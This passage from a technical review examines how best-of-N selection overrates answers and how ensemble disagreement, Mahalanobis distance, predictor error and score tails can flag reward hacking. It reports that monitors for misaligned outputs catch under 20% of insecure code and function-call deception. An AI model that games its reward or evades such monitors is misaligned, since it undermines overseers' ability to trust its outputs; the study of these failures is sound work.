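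Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino tested a pool of four small language models on grade-school mathematics, with each model serving in turn as the base model. They set the weights using 200 questions and tested them on the other 1,119. The table gives average accuracy for N from 20 to 200. The third column is the best result from selecting by one member's score or by the plain sum of the members' scores.

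| Base model | No selection | Best simple rule | Calibrated weights, top scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 1B | 43.7% | 59.4% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2, 1.5B | 44.1% | 63.2% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3, 0.6B | 63.6% | 75.5% | 76.9% |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 81.5% | 84.5% | 84.3% |

The calibration seems to have worked mainly by finding the strongest model in the pool. It gave Phi-3.5 a weight of 33.9 and Gemma about zero when Gemma was the base model. When Phi-3.5 was the base model, the pool contained no stronger model, and calibration did no better than the best simple rule.

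The weights can also be negative. In a multiple-choice test with an artificial evaluator, calibration gave the evaluator a negative weight once its accuracy fell below about 40%, roughly the level of guessing. Below that point, the evaluator's preference for an answer was evidence against it. A negative weight works only if the evaluator errs as consistently in use as it did on the labelled examples.

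SLOP does not respond to disagreement on a particular prompt, so by itself it cannot recognize an unfamiliar one. It does take account of how evaluators' errors overlap on average, and the paper shows how much that overlap matters. For m equally good evaluators choosing between two answers, with normally distributed scores and correlation η between them, the best achievable accuracy is

Φ(√(m / (σ²(1 + η(m − 1))))),

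where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ measures each evaluator's noise relative to its signal. At σ = 2, one evaluator is right 69% of the time. Nine independent ones would be right 93% of the time, but with η = 0.4 they reach only 77%, and no number of them would exceed 79%. The experiments covered only question answering and mathematics, and the paper suggests trying the method on models that control robots.

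### Panels of LLM judges

Judges from different companies might seem more independent than reward models trained on the same data. Researchers test this by calculating the effective number of judges,

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the actual number and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven families. On 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, with 100 human labels each, ρ was 0.39 and the nine judges were worth about 2.2. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, against 71.8% for the best single judge and a predicted 94% for independent judges. On two similar datasets, the best single judge clearly beat the panel.

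Choosing judges from different model families did little to reduce the correlation between their errors. The average correlation was 0.39 between families and 0.44 within them, and the two judges in each of the three most correlated pairs came from different families. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation.

Disagreement still helped predict whether the panel's verdict on a given question was wrong. The verdict was right 90.9% of the time when all nine judges gave the same answer and 63.1% of the time when any of them differed. These figures imply that the judges disagreed on 251 of the 280 questions the panel got wrong, but also on 430 of the 720 it got right. A controller that reduced selection pressure whenever the judges disagreed would therefore also reduce it on most of the questions the panel got right. Some of the disagreement came from questions on which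 people also disagreed.

Newer models make fewer errors but share more of them. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 preference pairs. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three judges provide about as much evidence as 1.4 independent ones. The error correlation between frontier models and five small open models was only 0.07.

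Adding the small models to six frontier judges doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT-5.6, Claude and Grok alone. A weak judge's dissent may therefore be useful even if its vote should not count equally. Hossain and colleagues also trained two judges that differed only in seed. Their errors correlated at 0.36–0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models, which is consistent with the results for reward models fine-tuned with different seeds.

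Low average correlation among judges does not guarantee a reliable majority vote. If only some judges share a blind spot, the average can fall while the vote becomes less reliable. Hossain and colleagues therefore recommend using a small set of trusted labels to identify which judges fail together. The problem can be worse when judges predict real outcomes. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), LLM judges predicted the results of A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product. The judges agreed with one another three to four times more strongly than with the actual results, and a panel of 16 votes provided about as much information as two independent votes.

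### From penalizing candidates to adjusting a prompt

Most of this research uses disagreement to change individual scores or the training process. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, return the candidate with the highest lower confidence bound on its reward, which is another way to penalize uncertainty. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) uses the minimum over an ensemble in preference training.

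| Study | Use of disagreement or uncertainty |
|---|---|
| Coste and colleagues; Eisenstein and colleagues | Lower candidates' scores, in both best-of-N and training |
| Liu, Lu and Sun | Lower candidates' scores in best-of-N |
| Ahmed and colleagues; *Provably avoiding over-optimization* | Make training more cautious |
| Hahami and colleagues | Derive a penalty for training |
| Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino | None per prompt; error correlations affect the fixed weights |
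| *RewardUQ* | Compare the quality of uncertainty estimates |
| Kohli | Measure how much evidence a panel provides |
| Hossain and colleagues | Choose which preference pairs to keep in a dataset |
| *The Judge Knows When It Knows* | Decide when to withhold a prediction |

None of these studies lowers N or β for a whole prompt, and a penalty per candidate is no substitute.

A controller could instead check whether the evaluators choose the same winner, which does not require their scores to share a zero point. Eisenstein and colleagues measured this kind of agreement, though not as a runtime signal. On summaries, two 3-billion-parameter reward models with different pretraining chose the same winner 78% of the time at N = 2, 40% at N = 16 and 26% at N = 64. The threshold for too much disagreement would therefore have to change with N.

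Evaluators can pick different winners even when selection is useful. They may be choosing among several equally good answers while agreeing that the rest are poor, and a random choice from all the candidates would discard that agreement. In the example with A, B and C, two evaluators choose B and two choose C, so the controller would detect a problem. Without B, all four would choose C, and the controller would have no reason to select less aggressively.

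## Distance from familiar outputs

Several reward models can agree on a bad answer if they all extend the same trend beyond their training data. Distance signals are meant to catch such answers with a single evaluator. The developer collects a reference set of familiar outputs and measures how far each new candidate is from it, on the assumption that the evaluator's scores are less reliable for distant candidates.

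Whether an output counts as familiar depends on the reference set. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), a safety filter for software built on language models, measures distance from the filter's own training examples, which shows directly when the filter is extrapolating. A developer who uses someone else's reward model may not have its training data. The developer can instead use a sample of ordinary outputs from the base model, but that sample shows what is normal for the generator, which may differ from the evaluator's training data.

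### Ways to measure distance

The simplest signal is the straight-line distance between a candidate's hidden state and the reference set's average, but this ignores how the reference outputs vary. Mahalanobis distance takes the variation into account. If z is a candidate's hidden state, μ is the reference set's mean, and the covariance matrix Σ records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together, the distance is

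D(z) = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)).

Suppose there are only two features, an answer's length and its number of reasoning steps, each measured in standard deviations from the average. In the reference set, longer answers usually have more steps, with a correlation of 0.9. The last column of the table assumes the features follow a normal distribution.

| Answer | Length | Steps | Straight-line distance | Mahalanobis distance | Reference answers at least as far out |
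|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | +2 | +2 | 2.83 | 2.05 | 1 in 8 |
| Q | +1 | −1 | 1.41 | 4.47 | 1 in 22,000 |

P is farther from the average in straight-line distance, but it follows the usual pattern that long answers have many steps. Q is longer than average but has fewer steps than average, a combination that almost never occurs in the reference set.

Real hidden states have thousands of features. Those in Llama 3 8B have 4,096, so their covariance matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries, which take a lot of data to estimate. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a simpler distance within each layer, dividing every feature by its own standard deviation and ignoring correlations. This works if anomalies show up mainly in features that normally vary little, as the paper reports. In the example, both features have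 the same standard deviation, so the simpler distance equals the straight-line distance and wrongly ranks P as the more unusual answer.

Measuring distance from a single mean can also mislead. If the reference set contains two distinct groups, the mean lies between them, where there may be no examples. *AdaptiveGuard* therefore measures the distance to the mean of its safe examples and to the mean of its unsafe ones, and uses the smaller distance.

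Likelihood under the base model takes even less compute to measure, because the model computes the probability of each token (a word or part of a word) as it writes. The probability of a whole answer shrinks with length, so the usual measure is perplexity, exp(−average log-probability per token). If every token has probability 0.5, a 100-token answer has a log-probability of −69 and a 200-token answer has −139, but both have a perplexity of 2. High perplexity indicates unusual text, but perplexity can miss repetitive text, a common result of reward hacking, because each repetition makes the next easier to predict and so tends to lower perplexity.

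*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) combines perplexity and Mahalanobis distance with guard models, which are classifiers that flag unsafe outputs. Adding both signals raised the average detection rate for misaligned outputs by 7 percentage points and helped on every test set but one. Mahalanobis distance helped most where the data looked clearly unfamiliar in the guard model's hidden states. Every method detected less than 20% of cases on insecure code and on deception in function calls. The insecure code result fits the earlier prediction that distance would miss faulty programs.

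Prediction error is a less direct measure. A network trains only on familiar outputs, learning to reproduce some fixed function of them. Its error should be low on similar outputs and high on strange ones, so it can serve as a distance. The idea comes from random network distillation, a method for encouraging reinforcement-learning agents to explore. In that method, the fixed function is a network with random weights, and the agent earns a bonus for reaching situations where the prediction error is high.

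### Caution

Yu and colleagues reverse the sign of that bonus and call the result caution. Their method has five steps:

1. Freeze the reward model and use the hidden state at its tenth layer as the target.
2. Sample answers from the base model to training questions. The answers need no labels.
3. Train a lightweight network, the predictor, to reproduce the target from the same question and answer.
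4. At runtime, compute the squared difference between prediction and target for each candidate.
5. Put the scores and the squared differences on a common scale, and return the candidate with the highest score − λ × squared difference.

They trained the predictor on up to 5,000 examples from GSM8K, then tested it on new GSM8K questions, on the harder mathematics problems in MATH-500, and on BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks outside mathematics. The evaluator was a small reward model from the OpenAssistant project. "Best" in the table is the highest accuracy at any N from 1 to 512.

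| Selection by | GSM8K, best | GSM8K, N = 512 | MATH-500, best | MATH-500, N = 512 | BigBench-Hard, best | BigBench-Hard, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 79.3% | 71.5% | 11.5% | 8.5% | 17.3% | 1.7% |
| Reward model with caution | 82.6% | 81.1% | 12.3% | 10.1% | 18.5% | 11.0% |
| Prediction error alone | 81.3% | 80.3% | 13.6% | 11.9% | 22.9% | 22.1% |

Caution removed most of the decline on GSM8K and also raised the peak. It helped on the other two sets, although the predictor had seen no questions from either. (The GSM8K figures differ slightly from those in the earlier table of penalty weights, which come from a separate comparison.)

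The choice of target features strongly affects accuracy. When Yu and colleagues replaced the reward model's hidden states with those of a random network, as in the original exploration method, no penalty weight raised the best GSM8K accuracy above the 78.9% that the reward model achieved alone in that comparison. At N = 512, accuracy was at most 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for caution. They conclude that the target features must already be meaningful for the task.

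A predictor that fits its training data better can be a worse detector. Four simplified predictors had training errors of 0.24 to 0.28 and gave accuracies of 81.3% to 82.2% at N = 512. Two predictors that had the same architecture as the reward model had about half the training error, 0.127, but gave accuracies of only 80.2% and 78.4%. This is probably because they also reproduced the hidden states of strange answers well. A perfect predictor would have no error on any answer, so its error would give no signal.

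Training error is therefore a poor guide to choosing a predictor. A worse fit is not always better either, since the simplified predictor with the highest error was not the best of the four. Depth had a more consistent effect. In a smaller test, on 100 problems with 100 answers each, final accuracy rose from 77% when the target and predictor used two layers to 84% when they used ten, though each problem counts for one percentage point. A developer needs labelled outputs to choose among such designs, even though training the predictor requires no labels.

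### What the prediction error detects

Yu and colleagues describe caution as detecting answers outside the reward model's training distribution, but their predictor learns what is typical of the base model, which they use as an efficient stand-in for that distribution. If the base model flatters the user in most of its answers and the reward model overrates flattery, the predictor will learn to treat flattery as normal. And an answer that is rare for the base model may closely resemble the reward model's training data.

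The paper's theory makes this substitution harder to justify. It represents each answer as a vector and assumes that the true reward depends on only a few directions. The evaluator's score captures those directions correctly but also depends on others that don't affect the true reward. If the relevant and irrelevant parts of the score vary equally, best-of-N gets 71% of the true reward available from its candidates, for any N. With a suitable penalty, the shortfall stays bounded while the available reward grows, so the percentage approaches 100.

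As N grows in this model, best-of-N falls further behind the best possible choice, but true reward never declines, so the theory does not describe the collapse seen in the experiments. The theory also analyses predictors with random targets, the version that performed poorly, and assumes that their training answers contain no irrelevant component. In the experiments, the training answers came from the same base model as the candidates. Trained on such answers, the theory's linear predictor would learn every direction in which they vary, and its error would be zero for every candidate. Caution presumably works in practice because a small predictor fits common answers better than rare ones, which would also explain why a more capable predictor can do worse.

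The case study suggests a simpler explanation for the gains. In one question, Sarah does 400 pounds of laundry, four times as much as David, and Raymond does half as much as Sarah. The correct answer, the difference between Raymond's and David's amounts, is 100 pounds. A wrong answer of 50 ranked first among 1,000 candidates under the reward model and 996th with caution. On another question, caution moved a correct answer from 976th place to first.

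The prompt asked for the final number after a marker of four hash signs. In this pair of examples and two others in the paper, the wrong answer left the marker out and the right one included it. A one-line format check could therefore have rejected all three wrong answers. Yu and colleagues note that on easier problems most answers contain the right number, but some are in the wrong format, and the penalty filters those out. A better test would apply a format check first and then measure whether caution still helps.

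On BigBench-Hard, the best policy was to ignore the evaluator and choose the most typical answer, which gave 22.1% accuracy at N = 512, twice that of the combined score. "Best" accuracy includes N = 1, where no selection takes place, so an unselected answer was right at most about 17% of the time. Choosing the most typical answer was therefore useful in itself. It resembles majority voting, which returns the most common answer, but the paper compares caution only with other selection rules, not with voting.

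A fixed λ stays the same even when following the evaluator on a new kind of prompt is worse than ignoring it. The appendix lists the main weight on uncertainty as 0.2 in one place and 0.8 in another. The GSM8K results match 0.8, which is λ = 4. At that value the score still has some influence, and on BigBench-Hard even that was too much. Always ignoring the reward model would have lost about a point on GSM8K at N = 512 and gained about 2 points on MATH-500 and 11 on BigBench-Hard.

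A controller could instead average the prediction error over all of a prompt's candidates and give the score less weight when the average is high. Caution does not do this, because it only compares candidates for the same prompt.

### Outliers in a compressed space

Evidence from a different kind of reward model casts doubt on distance in ordinary hidden states. InfoRM, which appeared in 2024, passes each answer through a narrow, noisy channel of 128 or 256 numbers before scoring it. Training maximizes

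fit to recorded preferences − compression weight × KL divergence of the channel's output from a standard normal distribution.

The divergence term penalizes every detail that the channel carries, so the network tends to keep only details that help predict preferences.

In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, an extended study of InfoRM, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) compared language models' answers before and after reinforcement learning. GPT-4 labelled an answer as hacked if it repeated itself severely, refused a harmless request, or strayed far from the question. The researchers then measured Mahalanobis distance in InfoRM's compressed space, using the answers from before reinforcement learning as the reference set. Across four language models and 15 datasets, hacked answers were much farther out than normal answers from the same trained models, which mostly overlapped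 with the reference answers. Straight-line distance and cosine distance, tested on one model and dataset, did not separate the groups clearly.

The distances also allow a statistical test. If the reference answers follow a normal distribution in k dimensions, their squared distances follow a chi-squared distribution with k degrees of freedom. With k = 128, a typical answer is about 11.3 from the mean, and 1% of answers are beyond about 13.0. Miao and colleagues use the share of answers beyond such a threshold to monitor training. When an ordinary reward model supplied the reward, the share stayed low at first and then rose sharply, so a developer could use it to decide when to stop training.

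At runtime, the same threshold would raise many false alarms. If 1% of ordinary answers exceed it, a set of 64 ordinary answers contains at least one flagged answer 47% of the time. The actual rate may be higher, because the researchers discarded the most distant answers from the reference set to make it approximately normal.

Miao and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for subtracting distance from the score. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of features, wᵀz, with features that average zero over the reference set. Let Δ be the error in the learned weights, and suppose that ΔᵀΣΔ is at most B. The score can then be too high by at most

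√B × √(zᵀ Σ⁻¹ z),

so the most pessimistic estimate is the score minus a multiple of the Mahalanobis distance. The uncertainty formula for a Bayesian last layer has the same form.

The derivation assumes that the reference answers come from the same distribution as the answers in the reward model's training comparisons. That is plausible when annotators compared outputs from the same model, but much less plausible when a developer combines a downloaded reward model with a different generator. The bound also covers only errors in learning what the annotators rewarded, so if the annotators share a bias, a reward model that learned it perfectly would have Δ = 0.

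Using the distance as a penalty during reinforcement learning helped most on prompts about avoiding harm. With Llama 2 7B on those prompts, GPT-4 preferred the model trained with the penalty 39.2% of the time and the one trained without it 16.3% of the time. On prompts about helpfulness, the figures were 28.2% and 24.2%.

In an ordinary reward model's hidden states, outliers did not reliably correspond to hacked answers. Miao and colleagues conclude that their distance test should be used only with InfoRM. The evidence for this contrast is thin, since it consists of plots of the two spaces, but the explanation is reasonable. An ordinary hidden state also records details such as topic and phrasing, so an answer can be far from the average for reasons unrelated to quality.

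Caution uses an ordinary reward model and still improves accuracy, which seems to conflict with the earlier result. Both can be true because the tasks differ. GSM8K answers follow a narrow pattern, so an unusual answer often breaks the required format or has another visible error. Good answers to open-ended chat prompts vary much more. Caution also learns a nonlinear function of the question and answer, which can represent more complicated patterns than a single mean and covariance matrix.

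The studies also measure success differently. Yu and colleagues test whether the selected answers are more often correct, which can happen whenever typical answers are better than unusual ones. Miao and colleagues test whether outliers are hacked answers, as judged by GPT-4, but the judging criteria favour that result because severe repetition and irrelevant text are unusual almost by definition. Their hacked answers also came from models trained against a reward model, so runtime selection may rarely encounter such answers. A more informative test for runtime selection would measure both kinds of distance for best-of-N winners on chat prompts, and check whether distant winners have lower true reward than nearby winners with the same score.

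### Closer outputs with more disagreement

In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report a case where distance and disagreement moved in opposite directions. The two should usually rise together if both track extrapolation. The researchers first trained three versions of Qwen3-14B on preference pairs, each with a stronger penalty than the last for departing from the original model. They then trained each version further by reinforcement learning, using an ensemble of three reward models as the evaluator.

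The more conservative versions wrote answers closer to the reward models' training data. Average cosine distance fell from 0.175 for the least conservative version to 0.163 for the most conservative. But the standard deviation among the three reward models' scores rose from 1.80 to 2.09. A controller using distance would have rated the evaluator as more reliable for the most conservative version, while one using disagreement would have rated it as less reliable.

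This result comes from three levels of conservatism in one model family. Sahoo and colleagues report perfect rank correlations, but three values can be ordered in only six ways, so a perfect correlation in one direction or the other would occur by chance one time in three. They also measured distance before the reinforcement learning and disagreement during it, so the answers that moved closer were not the same ones on which the reward models disagreed more.

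The paper's explanation is also inconsistent. It concludes that conservative training pushes answers out of the reward models' training distribution, but its own measurements show the answers moving closer to that distribution. It measures reward hacking as the gap between the changes in proxy score and true reward, each divided by its starting size. In the least conservative run, this gap fell as low as −3 million, which suggests that a starting value was close to zero. The claim that conservatism increases reward hacking is therefore weak.

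The difference between distance and disagreement may still be real, because cosine distance from a single average is a crude measure of familiarity. In the two-feature example, Q is closer to the average than P by straight-line distance but far rarer in the reference set. Answers could likewise move toward the center of the training data while becoming less like any actual example. Reward models might then disagree more about them, even though the measured distance had fallen.

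### Good answers that look unfamiliar

The reason to draw many candidates is to find answers the base model rarely writes. If it solves a problem once in 100 attempts, the correct solution is unusual for that model. A penalty on unusual answers can then cancel the benefit of searching.

Suppose the usual answers to a hard question are wrong, and each has a score of 1.0 and an uncertainty of 0. Another candidate takes an unusual approach and has a score of 2.0 and an uncertainty of 1.5. With λ = 1, its adjusted score is 0.5, so the system returns one of the usual wrong answers. This does no harm if the unusual candidate is also wrong and was overrated, but it loses the only correct answer if that candidate is correct. The score and uncertainty are the same in both cases, so no choice of λ can handle both correctly.

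*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) argues that this problem is built into the approach. A classifier's features reflect what helps it separate its training classes, so an input can be far from familiar inputs in those features and still belong to the same distribution, or be close to them and not belong. Using larger models, adding data or combining features with confidence scores does not remove the mismatch. Methods that directly estimate an input's probability avoid using those features but have other limitations.

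Distance can also mislead when the evaluator is a reward model. Even if an answer is correctly identified as new, the model may have learned a rule that applies to it well. Caution therefore shares a weakness that Yu and colleagues criticized in distribution-level pessimism, because it penalizes unfamiliarity without measuring whether a particular score is too high.

Their own results suggest that selecting for typicality sometimes does little harm. On MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard, it improved accuracy, although at least three quarters of the selected answers were wrong even at the best settings. The prediction error may have depended mostly on format and style, which a rare correct answer can share with common wrong ones. The harm could be much larger on tasks where a good answer needs an unusual form, such as a new kind of proof or a program with a different structure.

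A developer can measure this drawback by labelling only the prompts on which the penalty changes the winner. If the original winner was correct on 40 of 100 such prompts and the replacement on 55, the penalty helps overall. Repeating the comparison on hard prompts alone would show whether the penalty is discarding rare solutions, which an average over mostly easy prompts could hide.

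## Signals read from the scores alone

The system already computes scores to choose among candidates, so using them as a signal requires no extra measurements. Measuring disagreement requires extra evaluators, and measuring distance requires a reference set and usually access to hidden states. Best-of-Tails, the method of Hsu and colleagues, uses the highest scores on a prompt to decide how cautiously to select a candidate. It needs no second model and no labels at runtime, and it changes the selection rule for the whole prompt rather than penalizing individual candidates.

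### From top scores to a selection rule

The method has four steps:

1. Draw N candidates, score them, and divide every score by the highest score the evaluator could give, so that scores run from 0 to 1.
2. Sort the scores from highest to lowest, s₁, s₂ and so on, and compute the tail index κ from the top K. The formula is the Hill estimator, a standard tool for studying extreme values: κ = the average, for i from 1 to K, of log[(1 − s_(K+1)) / (1 − s_i)].
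3. Set α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀), where κ₀ is a constant that the developer chooses.
4. Pick a candidate at random, giving a score s the weight [1 + (α − 1)βs]^(1/(α − 1)).

As α approaches 1, the weight becomes e^(βs), which is soft best-of-N. At α = 2 it is 1 + βs, the gentler linear weighting of chi-squared pessimism. When κ equals κ₀, α is 1.5, halfway between the two. Here are two invented prompts with K = 4 and κ₀ = 0.1.

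| Prompt | Top five scores | κ | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-scoring | 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.75 | 0.81 | 1.89 |
| Low-scoring | 0.50, 0.49, 0.48, 0.47, 0.46 | 0.05 | 1.32 |

On the high-scoring prompt, the fifth score is 0.25 below the maximum and the top score is 0.05 below it, a ratio of 5. The same ratios for the second, third and fourth scores are 2.5, 1.67 and 1.25, and the logarithms of all four ratios average 0.81. On the low-scoring prompt, no ratio exceeds 1.08. Best-of-Tails therefore treats the high-scoring prompt as riskier.

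Step 4 omits the constant that the exact rule adds to every score, as does the proportional form of the chi-squared rule. The table gives the probability of returning the top scorer when the five candidates with the listed scores are the only ones and β = 100, a value from one of the paper's tests.

| Rule, with β = 100 | High-scoring prompt | Low-scoring prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Soft best-of-N | 0.99 | 0.64 |
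| Step 4 as written | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| Same α, with the constant | 1.00 | 0.61 |

As written, step 4 chooses almost at random on both prompts. With a large β, the weights approach s^(1/(α − 1)), and raising β further no longer makes the choice less random. Developers need to check the selection probabilities to see how selective the rule is, because α alone doesn't show this.

### Two meanings of "heavy tail"

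Hsu and colleagues use "heavy tail" to describe a large κ, meaning that many candidates score near the maximum. In their model, the fraction of candidates that score within u of the maximum is u^(1/κ). The fraction within 0.1 of the maximum is 79% at κ = 10, 10% at κ = 1, and one in 10 billion at κ = 0.1.

Kwa and colleagues studied a different kind of heavy tail, in the evaluator's error. These errors produce an occasional score far above the rest, while most candidates stay far from the maximum. Best-of-Tails handles such an outlier inconsistently. If the top five scores are 0.95, 0.50, 0.49, 0.48 and 0.47, κ is 0.62 and α is 1.86, so the method is cautious. The outlier contributes 0.59 of that κ with K = 4, but would contribute only about 0.07 with K = 32. Drawing more candidates would make the method less cautious about the outlier, even though it increases the danger from extreme errors.

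### Dependence on the scale

The value of κ depends on the maximum score the developer assumes. This is a problem for reward models trained on comparisons, because their scores have no natural upper limit.

| Normalization | High-scoring prompt | Low-scoring prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum of 1, as above | κ = 0.81, α = 1.89 | κ = 0.05, α = 1.32 |
| Maximum of 2 | κ = 0.11, α = 1.52 | κ = 0.02, α = 1.14 |
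| Maximum set to the prompt's own top score | κ infinite, α = 2 | κ infinite, α = 2 |
| Scores replaced by evenly spaced ranks | κ = 0.81, α = 1.89 | κ = 0.81, α = 1.89 |

Converting scores to quantiles makes soft best-of-N independent of the evaluator's scale, but here it would give every prompt the same κ and so erase the signal. When the maximum is very far above the scores, κ becomes proportional to the average gap between the top K scores and the next-highest score, so it measures only their spread.

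Hsu and colleagues set κ₀ to the median κ across prompts, which partly offsets a change in scale. This also makes the caution on each prompt relative to the other prompts, so about half the prompts get an α above 1.5 however reliable the evaluator is.

### Why a crowded top might call for caution

The argument for the method starts from an upper bound on regret for one prompt. In that bound, a distortion factor multiplies the evaluator's error ε. The factor is the square root of the average, over the base model's answers, of

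(probability after selection / probability under the base model)²,

so it is 1 if selection changes nothing. The bound takes ε as given. κ is therefore meant to show how much selection amplifies the evaluator's error, and the method never estimates the error itself.

For large κ, Hsu and colleagues approximate the distortion of soft best-of-N as 1 + β²/(4κ), which grows without limit as β rises, while the distortion of linear weights stays bounded. For small κ, they find that exponential weights raise the average score more than linear weights. They conclude that selection should be pessimistic when many responses score near the top and optimistic when few do.

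However, the approximations hold only for gentle selection. At β = 100 and κ = 10, the formula gives a distortion of 251, but the exact value under the paper's model of the scores is 1.25. When most candidates are close to the maximum, favoring the highest scores hardly narrows the choice. At κ = 0.1, the exact distortion is about 164,000, because exponential weights concentrate on extremely rare answers. The distortion term alone would then justify more caution on the sparse prompt, whereas the method applies less. At β = 1, the order agrees with the paper's, but the two values, 1.01 and 1.004, are too close to matter much.

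These figures assume unlimited sampling. For ordinary best-of-N, distortion depends only on N, whatever the shape of the scores, and is about 23 at N = 1,024. The main evidence for Best-of-Tails therefore comes from its experiments.

### Experiments and limits

Hsu and colleagues used 1,319 problems from GSM8K, 512 from MATH, about 200 college mathematics and chemistry questions from the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, and 805 open-ended prompts from AlpacaFarm. On the first three sets, they paired three base models (Gemma 2B, Llama 3B and Mistral 7B) with four reward models of 1.4 to 8 billion parameters, for 36 combinations of dataset, base model and reward model. On AlpacaFarm, they paired the same reward models with a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model and used another reward model, trained on human preferences, as the true reward. They generated 4,096 candidates per prompt, or 12,600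 on AlpacaFarm. From these they sampled sets of N candidates, with N up to 1,024 and K = √N, and averaged the results over ten trials.

The paper presents its results as plotted curves and describes three patterns, with an example of each:

| Combination | Result for Best-of-Tails |
|---|---|
| Mistral 7B with the Gemma reward model, on MATH | Higher true reward than every other rule tested |
| Llama 3B with the Llama reward model, on MMLU | About the same as best-of-N |
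| Gemma 2B with the Gemma reward model, on GSM8K | About the same as chi-squared pessimism |

Two of the three are ties with an existing rule, but a tie is still useful if the developer doesn't know in advance which rule will do better. On AlpacaFarm with the Llama reward model, true reward eventually fell as N grew for best-of-N and soft best-of-N, but not for Best-of-Tails.

Hsu and colleagues compared Best-of-Tails with best-of-N, soft best-of-N (α = 1) and chi-squared pessimism (α = 2), but not with a fixed intermediate α, such as 1.5, for every prompt. Its advantage could therefore come entirely from using an intermediate α, rather than from adjusting α to each prompt. In a further test, with Gemma 2B and the 8-billion-parameter reward model on GSM8K, they varied κ₀ from 0.001 to 5 and found that intermediate values worked best. But changing κ₀ changes both the average α and how much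 α varies, so this test doesn't separate the two explanations. They also found that κ varied widely across 500 AlpacaFarm prompts, which shows that score shapes differ but not that different shapes need different rules.

The authors warn that κ can be noisy below about 50 samples. Its standard error is roughly κ/√K, which is 50% of κ at N = 16 and 18% at N = 1,024. They call the formula for α a heuristic and say that κ₀ and K need validation. A developer who validates them against true reward will need labels, even though the system runs without them.

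They also acknowledge that the method is limited when the score distribution has several peaks. Suppose four candidates score 0.95, 0.94, 0.93 and 0.92, and the rest score 0.40 or less. With K = 4, κ is 2.24 and α is 1.96. If a fifth candidate scores 0.91, κ drops to 0.34 and α to 1.77. The method is therefore most cautious when there is a small group of high scores, which is also the pattern one would hope to see when a few candidates are correct and the evaluator recognizes them.

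### The same scores with opposite meanings

The shape of the score distribution cannot show whether high-scoring answers are good or overrated. Suppose half the answers to a prompt are correct. The evaluator's raw scores average 0 for both correct and wrong answers, but the standard deviation is 1 in one group and 2 in the other. An answer that scores 4 has a 99.5% probability of being correct if the correct answers vary more, but only 0.5% if the wrong answers do. The overall score distribution is the same in both cases, so κ and any other function of the scores would behave the same way too. With a large N, the top-scoring answer is almost certainly correct in the first case and almost certainly wrong in the second.

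Gui and colleagues prove the general version for answers that are either right or wrong. The chance that an answer is correct depends on how common its score is among correct answers relative to wrong ones. That ratio can't be recovered from the overall score distribution, which mixes the two groups. Yano and colleagues make the same point about tails, showing that best-of-N can keep improving under a heavy-tailed score distribution if most of the top-scoring answers are correct.

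A rule that uses only scores needs an assumption about which scores belong to good answers. The early-stopping rule of Yano and colleagues fits two overlapping normal distributions to a prompt's scores and explicitly assumes that the group with the higher mean is correct. If the lower group has the larger spread, the rule estimates the number of samples at which that group's highest score will catch up with the other group's, and stops sampling there. In their data, correct answers had higher average scores, and the scores of wrong answers often had a larger spread. If the lower group is actually correct, however, the rule stops just when more sampling would start to help. Yano and colleagues report that this mistake is rare with well-trained reward models, and they add a safeguard against it.

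They tested the rule on 2,878 pairs of a base model and a problem from a mathematics or programming benchmark, with 10,000 answers per pair. With a reward model that was especially prone to reward hacking, the rule improved accuracy and used fewer samples on the datasets where best-of-N declined, but it did not improve accuracy on the others. The rule never stops before 32 candidates, because its approximation is poor for small samples. It therefore could not have helped with the six reward models that did harm on MBPP+ in the October 2026 audit, since their best N was 1 or 2.

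Some methods use the same kind of information only to save computation. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) fits an exponential curve to the upper half of a prompt's transformed scores and stops sampling when the best score so far exceeds a cautious estimate of the value of continued sampling. The method assumes the scores are accurate, so if an overrated answer appears early, it may stop sooner and return that answer.

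In the audit by Gui and colleagues, the spread of the top scores was no better than chance as a warning signal. That result depends heavily on one task, because eight of the nine trials in which a lower N clearly helped were on MBPP+. Gui and colleagues could not run Best-of-Tails itself because the public scores included negative values and had no known maximum. Their test also compared combinations of task and reward model, whereas Best-of-Tails compares prompts within one combination.

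## Conformal guarantees, abstention and escalation

A Mahalanobis distance of 13, or a spread of 2 points among five evaluators, does not by itself show how likely a score is to be wrong. Conformal prediction is a family of statistical methods that attach an error rate to such numbers by checking them against labelled examples. It requires no model of how the errors arise, but new cases must come from the same source as the labelled ones, and choosing the highest-scoring candidate breaks that condition.

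### A ten-answer example

Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, apply the most common version, split conformal prediction, to the ratings of LLM judges. It has three steps:

1. Collect a calibration set of n answers with known true rewards, none of them used to train the evaluator.
2. Compute a nonconformity score for each answer, a number that is large when the evaluator's score fits the truth badly. The absolute difference between score and truth gives an interval around the score. For a lower bound, the overestimate (proxy score minus true reward) is enough.
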